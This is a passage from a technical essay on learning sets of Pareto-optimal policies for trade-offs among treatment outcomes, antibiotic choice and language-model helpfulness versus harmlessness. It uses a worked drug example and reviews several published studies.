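The simplest way to build a set of policies is to try many weights and learn the best policy for each. In the drug example, with the weights on efficacy and savings both at 1, the best policy treats types 1, 2 and 4 if v is below 1, types 1 and 4 if it is between 1 and 3, and types 1, 3 and 4 if it is above 3. If savings gets a much larger weight, the best policy treats only type 1, and then nobody. Trying many weights therefore finds every rule in the table except treating everyone.

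Evenly spaced weights don't give evenly spaced policies. Raising the weight v from 0.9 to 1.1 withdraws the drug from a quarter of all patients, but raising it further to 2.9 changes nothing. When v is exactly 1, all lotteries for type 2 tie, so a weight, like a penalty, can't select a particular lottery.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) criticize weighted sums more strongly in *Learning the Optimal Policy for Balancing Short-Term and Long-Term Rewards*. Like Bian and colleagues, they say that weighted sums miss Pareto-optimal policies when the set of achievable averages is not convex. They also say that weighted sums give only suboptimal policies when the rewards are related.

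The criticism about related rewards is mistaken. If a policy has the highest possible weighted sum for some positive weights, no other policy can do at least as well on every objective and better on one, because that other policy would then have a higher weighted sum. This holds even when the rewards are related, since the average of a weighted sum depends only on the average of each reward. A theorem in the same paper converts preferences into weights, and the resulting policy treats a patient exactly when the weighted sum of the expected effects is positive.

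Weighted sums can miss some Pareto-optimal policies, as critics say, when the set of achievable average outcomes is not convex. A hospital that can choose randomly between any two policies, with any probabilities, can achieve any average between theirs, so its set is convex. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 proof that weighted sums can then find every Pareto-optimal policy in reinforcement learning. It also gives an example in which weighted sums miss some policies when randomising is not allowed.

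Röpke uses the term *convex coverage set* for the policies that no mixture of other policies dominates. This smaller set is enough for anyone whose utility is a weighted sum of the objectives.

The outcomes of fixed rules form a nearly convex set if the rules can use enough detail about patients, as the rule about dates of birth shows. Weighted sums therefore fail mainly when the hospital restricts its policies to a few large groups, a short guideline or a simple formula. They can also fail when utility is not a weighted sum. For example, a hospital that cares about the lower of two averages may want one particular lottery, and no choice of weights can single it out.

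### Minimising the worst shortfall

Chebyshev scalarisation can find the policies that weighted sums miss. It chooses the policy π that minimises

maxₖ wₖ(zₖ − Vₖ(π))

where Vₖ(π) is the policy's average on component k and zₖ is the best average that any policy achieves on that component. The difference is the policy's shortfall. The method multiplies each shortfall by a weight and judges the policy by the largest result.

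In the drug example, the best achievable averages are 2.5 for efficacy, 0 for savings and 0.75 for well-being. The table uses weights of 2, 1 and 2.

| Who gets the drug | Shortfalls | Weighted shortfalls | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.5, 0, 0.75 | 5, 0, 1.5 | 5 |
| Type 1 | 1.5, 0.25, 0.5 | 3, 0.25, 1 | 3 |
| Types 1 and 4 | 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Types 1, 3 and 4 | 1.25, 0.75, 0 | 2.5, 0.75, 0 | 2.5 |
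| Types 1, 2 and 4 | 0, 0.75, 0.75 | 0, 0.75, 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Everyone | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Types 1 and 4, and 40% of type 2 | 0.45, 0.6, 0.45 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.9 |

Among fixed rules, treating everyone is best. If the hospital allows lotteries, it should treat types 1 and 4 and 40% of type 2.

The same approach works for any Pareto-optimal policy. Weighting each component by one divided by the policy's shortfall on that component makes every weighted shortfall equal 1. If a shortfall is zero, zₖ has to be raised slightly first. Another policy could then have a smaller worst weighted shortfall only by doing better on every component, which no policy does.

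The method can also return a policy that isn't Pareto-optimal. The lottery that treats half of type 2 has weighted shortfalls of 0.75, 0.625 and 1, so its largest weighted shortfall is 1, the same as for treating everyone. If these were the only two policies, the method would score them equally, although the lottery is better on two components and worse on none. Qiu and colleagues prove that a smoothed version of the formula distinguishes such policies better.

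They prefer Chebyshev scalarisation to weighted sums because the weights give more control over the result. The formula contains a maximum, which makes it hard to optimise directly, so their algorithm alternates between improving the policy for some temporary weights and updating those weights to reflect where the policy falls short. They prove that the amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as much data. Another version explores the possible actions once, without any weights, and can then compute policies for any number of different weights without exploring again. Unrestricted exploration is acceptable in a simulator but not in a hospital, where it would mean trying treatments on patients just to see what happens.

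### Preference vectors and gradient steps

The method that Yang and colleagues propose divides the space of possible averages into regions, one for each of several preference vectors. A vector such as (0.94, 0.34) indicates how much the user cares about short-term and long-term results. The method searches each region separately:

1. Start with a random policy and adjust it until its averages fall in the region.
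2. For each objective, calculate the gradient, which is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to improve that objective fastest.
3. Combine the gradients into a step that improves every objective at once while staying in the region.
4. Repeat until no such step exists.

If the gradients for two objectives are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the combined step is (0.5, 0.5), which improves both. If they are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), any step that improves one objective worsens the other, so the search stops.

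Yang and colleagues say that the search always ends at a Pareto-optimal policy. With a neural network, though, stopping shows only that no small change improves every objective, so a very different policy might still be better on all of them.

The researchers tested the method on data from 747 children in a study of home visits (IHDP) and 2,570 people in a study of job training (JOBS). They used real personal characteristics but simulated one short-term and one long-term outcome for each person. They tried ten preference vectors and compared the method with weighted sums that used the same vectors as weights. The results are averages over 50 runs.

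The main measure was half the short-term gain plus half the long-term gain. The new method did better than the weighted-sum method for seven of the ten vectors on IHDP and for all ten on JOBS. But that measure is a weighted sum, so no policy can score higher than the one that truly maximizes it. On IHDP, the weighted-sum method scored lower with the nearly equal weights (0.76, 0.64) than with the very unequal weights (0.34, 0.94), at 40.0 versus 43.6. It probably failed to find the best policy for its own weights, so the comparison is better evidence of how well each method searches than of the merits of weighted sums.

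For someone who wants a set of policies, it is more useful to compare both totals.

| | Highest short-term total | Highest long-term total |
|---|---|---|
| IHDP, preference vectors | 523.8 | 397.6 |
| IHDP, weighted sums | 524.7 | 400.5 |
| JOBS, preference vectors | 1,618.4 | 1,233.6 |
| JOBS, weighted sums | 1,612.3 | 1,230.5 |

On JOBS, one of the new method's policies beats all ten weighted-sum policies on both totals. On IHDP, four of the 20 policies are Pareto-optimal, two from each method, and the weighted-sum policies cover a wider range.

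The preference vectors also had little influence on the results. On IHDP, putting all the weight on the short term produced totals of 522.8 and 386.2, and putting it all on the long term produced 523.6 and 387.9, so a user who asked for better short-term results would have got slightly worse ones.

Yang and colleagues also translate each vector into the lowest short-term average the user should be willing to accept, which is easier to understand than a direction. On JOBS, this minimum falls from 0.878 to 0.737 as the emphasis moves from the short term to the long term. However, the minimums are hard to reconcile with the results. On IHDP, the minimum for the short-term vector is 0.82, but a total of 522.8 for 747 children averages only 0.70 per child.

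In *Pareto-Optimal Estimation and Policy Learning on Short-term and Long-term Treatment Effects*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) study a similar conflict in choosing a dose. A higher dose may speed up recovery but cause severe side effects years later, so each dose gives a different trade-off.

### Putting one objective first

Lexicographic learning applies a priority order to whole policies. The hospital finds the policies with the best average on its most important objective, then picks the one among them that does best on the next. Applying the order strictly leaves little choice. If efficacy comes first, the only candidate is treating types 1, 2 and 4, so the other objectives never matter, and if savings come first, nobody gets the drug.

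Most practical versions therefore allow some slack. Suppose the hospital accepts any policy within 0.5 points of the best average efficacy, then maximises well-being. Only two fixed rules meet the resulting threshold of 2, and treating everyone has the higher well-being of the two. The hospital does better if it treats types 1 and 4 and a third of type 2, chosen by lottery, which gives an efficacy of 2 and a well-being of 0.33. Increasing the slack from zero produces a set of policies.

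The hospital measures slack from the best available policy rather than between each pair, so slack can't create the cycles that appeared when small differences between individual outcomes counted as ties. But the choice can depend on policies that nobody adopts. If a new policy had an efficacy of 3 and terrible side effects, the minimum efficacy would rise to 2.5 and rule out the policy of treating everyone, even if the hospital rejected the new policy.

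### Rules that return several treatments

A hospital can also leave part of the decision open. In *Set-Valued Dynamic Treatment Regimes for Competing Outcomes*, Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2014) proposed rules that recommend a set of treatments for each patient. The rules exclude a treatment only if another is clearly better, ignoring differences too small to matter clinically.

With a threshold of 2 points on every component, such a rule would recommend the following in the drug example:

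| Patient type | Changes | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | +4, −1, +1 | the drug |
| Type 2 | +3, −1, −2 | either |
| Type 3 | −2, −1, +1 | standard care |
| Type 4 | +3, −1, +1 | the drug |

Type 2 patients can now choose for themselves, so the rule needs neither weights nor a lottery. Without the threshold, the extra cost alone would prevent the drug from being clearly better for anyone, and the rule would recommend both options to every patient.

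Treatment over several stages makes the calculation harder. The value of a treatment today depends on what the patient will choose later, and a set of options doesn't specify that choice. If ten kinds of patient each have two options at the next stage, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of choices. Laber and colleagues use an optimisation program to work through them.

### Choosing an antibiotic

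*Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) shows how useful a set of policies can be with real patients. The study used records of 15,806 specimens from women with uncomplicated urinary tract infections at two Boston hospitals. Doctors must usually prescribe an antibiotic several days before laboratory results show which ones would work. They can pick one of two narrow-spectrum drugs, or one of two broad-spectrum drugs that are more likely to work but do more to spread resistance.

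The laboratory had tested each specimen against all four drugs. The researchers therefore knew whether each infection was resistant to every drug, including the three its patient did not receive, which is very unusual in medicine. They gave each possible prescription a score:

ω × (1 if the drug works) + (1 − ω) × (1 if it is narrow-spectrum)

A policy predicts each drug's chance of working and prescribes the one with the highest expected score. When ω, the weight on the drug working, is 0.88, the policy prescribes a broad-spectrum drug only if it is at least 0.12/0.88, or about 14 percentage points, more likely to work than the best narrow-spectrum drug. Changing ω gives a different policy. Boominathan and colleagues could ignore policies that choose drugs at random because, when the score is a weighted sum, some fixed rule always does at least as well.

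They trained the policies on specimens from 2007 to 2013 and tested them on 3,941 from 2014 to 2016. The table compares the doctors with two policies from the set.

| | Ineffective prescriptions | Broad-spectrum prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 11.9% | 33.6% |
| Policy that favours effectiveness | 9.0% | 28.2% |
| Policy that favours narrow-spectrum drugs | 10.8% | 1.0% |

Both policies beat the doctors on both objectives. Moving from the first policy to the second avoids about 15 broad-spectrum prescriptions for each additional ineffective one. Someone choosing ω in advance would not have known how favourable this trade-off was.

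Two other methods gave very similar results. One prescribed the least costly drug among those it predicted would work, and the other learned what to prescribe directly, without first predicting each drug's effect. The direct method could also leave cases to doctors. When it left them 85% of cases, its prescriptions for the rest were ineffective 3.1 percentage points less often than the doctors' own.

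The doctors' prescriptions worked in 88.1% of cases. Based on these averages alone, the policy that favours narrow-spectrum drugs could have failed in anywhere from 0% to about 12.3% (10.8/88.1) of those cases. Researchers could count those failures in this dataset instead of estimating bounds, but the count would cover only resistance measured in the laboratory, since nobody observed the side effects of drugs the women didn't take.

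In *Algorithmic antibiotic decision-making in urinary tract infection*, Howard, Green and colleagues (2026) get their weights from clinicians. They asked 49 British prescribers to rank fictional antibiotics that differed in features such as toxicity, cost and whether patients could take them by mouth. An algorithm combines these weights with predictions for 13 real antibiotics. It gives more weight to effectiveness when a patient is severely ill, so the trade-off varies between patients.

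In a simulation with 336 emergency patients from Boston, 75.6% of the algorithm's choices were drugs that would work and that the World Health Organization prefers, compared with 11.9% of the choices made by the doctors who treated the patients. The algorithm picked an oral drug in 69% of cases, compared with 22.6% for the doctors. The comparison favors the algorithm because its weights reward some of the features that the researchers measured. Part of the gap may also reflect differences between British and American practice.

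Howard and colleagues in effect have a set of policies, because the weights differed between specialties. Gentamicin had the highest typical value with weights from surgeons or intensive care doctors, while nitrofurantoin had the highest with every other specialty's weights. The algorithm favoured oral drugs more with general practitioners' weights, but only five general practitioners took part.

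### Learning from people who can't choose

Another way to learn what people care about is to show them pairs of results and ask which they prefer. Most such methods assume that there is always an answer, and researchers often discard pairs that people can't compare. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats these pairs as evidence that the objectives conflict. A person can say that the first result is better, the second is better, the two are equally good, or they are incomparable.

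Their model gives each answer a score based on the differences d₁, d₂ and so on between the two options, and a higher score makes an answer more likely:

- First better: half the sum of the differences
- Second better: minus half the sum
- Equally good: a constant α
- Incomparable: γ√n × (standard deviation of the differences) + β, where n is the number of components

The probability of each answer is proportional to e raised to its score. One example uses efficacy and well-being as the outcomes, with γ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0. For a type 2 patient, the drug changes efficacy by +3 and well-being by −2. The scores are then 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 3.5, so the probability of "incomparable" is 90%. For a type 1 patient, the changes are +4 and +1, and the most likely answer is that the drug is better, with a probability of 55%.

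Such answers don't always determine the components. With three components, changes of (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 2) have the same sum and the same standard deviation, so the model predicts the same answers for both, even though only the second includes a loss. Many different sets of components can therefore fit the same answers and lead to different Pareto-optimal policies. Drago and colleagues also prove that with two or more components, fitting any model that meets their basic requirements is a non-convex problem, so software may return a poor fit.

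### Language models that read the weights

Learning a separate policy for each set of weights takes a lot of compute when the policy is a language model. A developer can instead train one model that takes the weights as an input. Röpke describes the same approach for smaller networks, which take both the current state and the weights as inputs.

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) put the weights in the prompt as an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, their method, MAESTRO, draws random weights, lets the model respond, and rewards it with the weighted sum of its helpfulness and harmlessness scores. It also keeps adjusting the distribution it draws from, so that the model trains most on the weights where it currently scores worst. Earlier methods fixed this distribution in advance, and Lee and colleagues found that the best choice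 depended on the objectives. Drawing mostly balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but badly for humour and helpfulness.

In one example, a user asks which animals they can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it adds that the user should check local laws and have a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer.

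Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023, to be harmless and helpful. MAESTRO took 8.95 hours of processor time, while training 11 separate models that weighted the two goals differently took 101.94 hours. MAESTRO's results were as good as or better than those of the separate models. It also stayed ahead when the researchers scored the responses with reward models not used in training, while one competing method did much worse.

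A low score for a given set of weights may mean that the model needs more training with those weights, but it may also mean that no response could score well, in which case extra training would achieve little. The test also measures average scores over many prompts, so a model can offer an excellent range of trade-offs and still give some users dangerous answers.

### Adding harm as an objective

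Pareto-optimal treatment policies can harm individuals for the same reason. For example, treating types 1, 2 and 4 is Pareto-optimal but lowers the well-being of type 2. Even switching to a policy that dominates the old one can leave some people worse off. When the hospital switches from treating everyone to the lottery for half of type 2, type 3 patients lose a point of well-being, and the type 2 patients who miss out lose three points of efficacy.

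The hospital can add the harm rate as another objective to minimise. Suppose it has no blood test and must give everyone either a drug with the original pattern of changes or one with the swapped pattern. The two drugs have identical averages, so both are Pareto-optimal. If the hospital also minimises the share of patients who lose efficacy or well-being, only the drug with the swapped pattern remains Pareto-optimal. If it instead minimises the net harm value, with double weight on well-being, only the original drug does.

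Adding harm as an objective removes a policy from the set only when another policy has exactly the same average outcomes and causes less harm. It keeps every other policy and may add some that were previously dominated but harm fewer people than the policies that dominated them. The set then shows how much harm each policy causes but doesn't limit it, so a hospital that wants a limit has to set one separately.

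The methods for finding the set need little change because a policy's harm rate behaves like any other average. It is the average over patients of the chance that a patient is treated multiplied by the chance that treatment harms them. Varying the weight on this rate is the same as varying the penalty in Li and colleagues' method, and their policies for simulated HIV patients already form a small set of this kind. Since the harm rate can rarely be identified from data, a cautious hospital could minimise its upper bound instead.

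Each new objective also makes the set larger. If two policies differ at random on three independent objectives, one dominates the other a quarter of the time, but with six objectives only about 3% of the time. The hospital can keep the list short by accepting an approximate set. Röpke defines this as a set that contains, for every Pareto-optimal policy, a policy within a chosen distance of it on every objective.

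### Who picks from the set

Choosing a policy from the set still means deciding how much each objective matters. Pareto-optimality is a weak reason to choose a policy, since treating nobody is Pareto-optimal whenever the drug costs money. An insurer could choose that policy and truthfully say that no other policy is better on every objective. The hospital should therefore publish the whole set, including the harm rates, and explain its choice.

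Whoever chooses a policy from the set should check it on new data. If 20 policies are equally good and each estimate has an independent standard error of one point, the policy that looks best will seem about 1.9 points better than it is, on average. Similarly, the true harm rate of a policy chosen for its low estimated harm rate tends to be higher than the estimate.

Patients should choose when the consequences fall mainly on them, as they do for a patient with type 2 diabetes whose insurer pays for the drug. She only has to choose between two treatments, not set a policy for the whole hospital. But when a woman with an infection takes a broad-spectrum antibiotic, she benefits while future patients bear most of the harm from resistance, so a hospital or public health body has better grounds for setting that trade-off. The developer of a language model has a similar reason to set a minimum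 harmlessness weight, since telling a user how to make a bomb puts other people at risk too.
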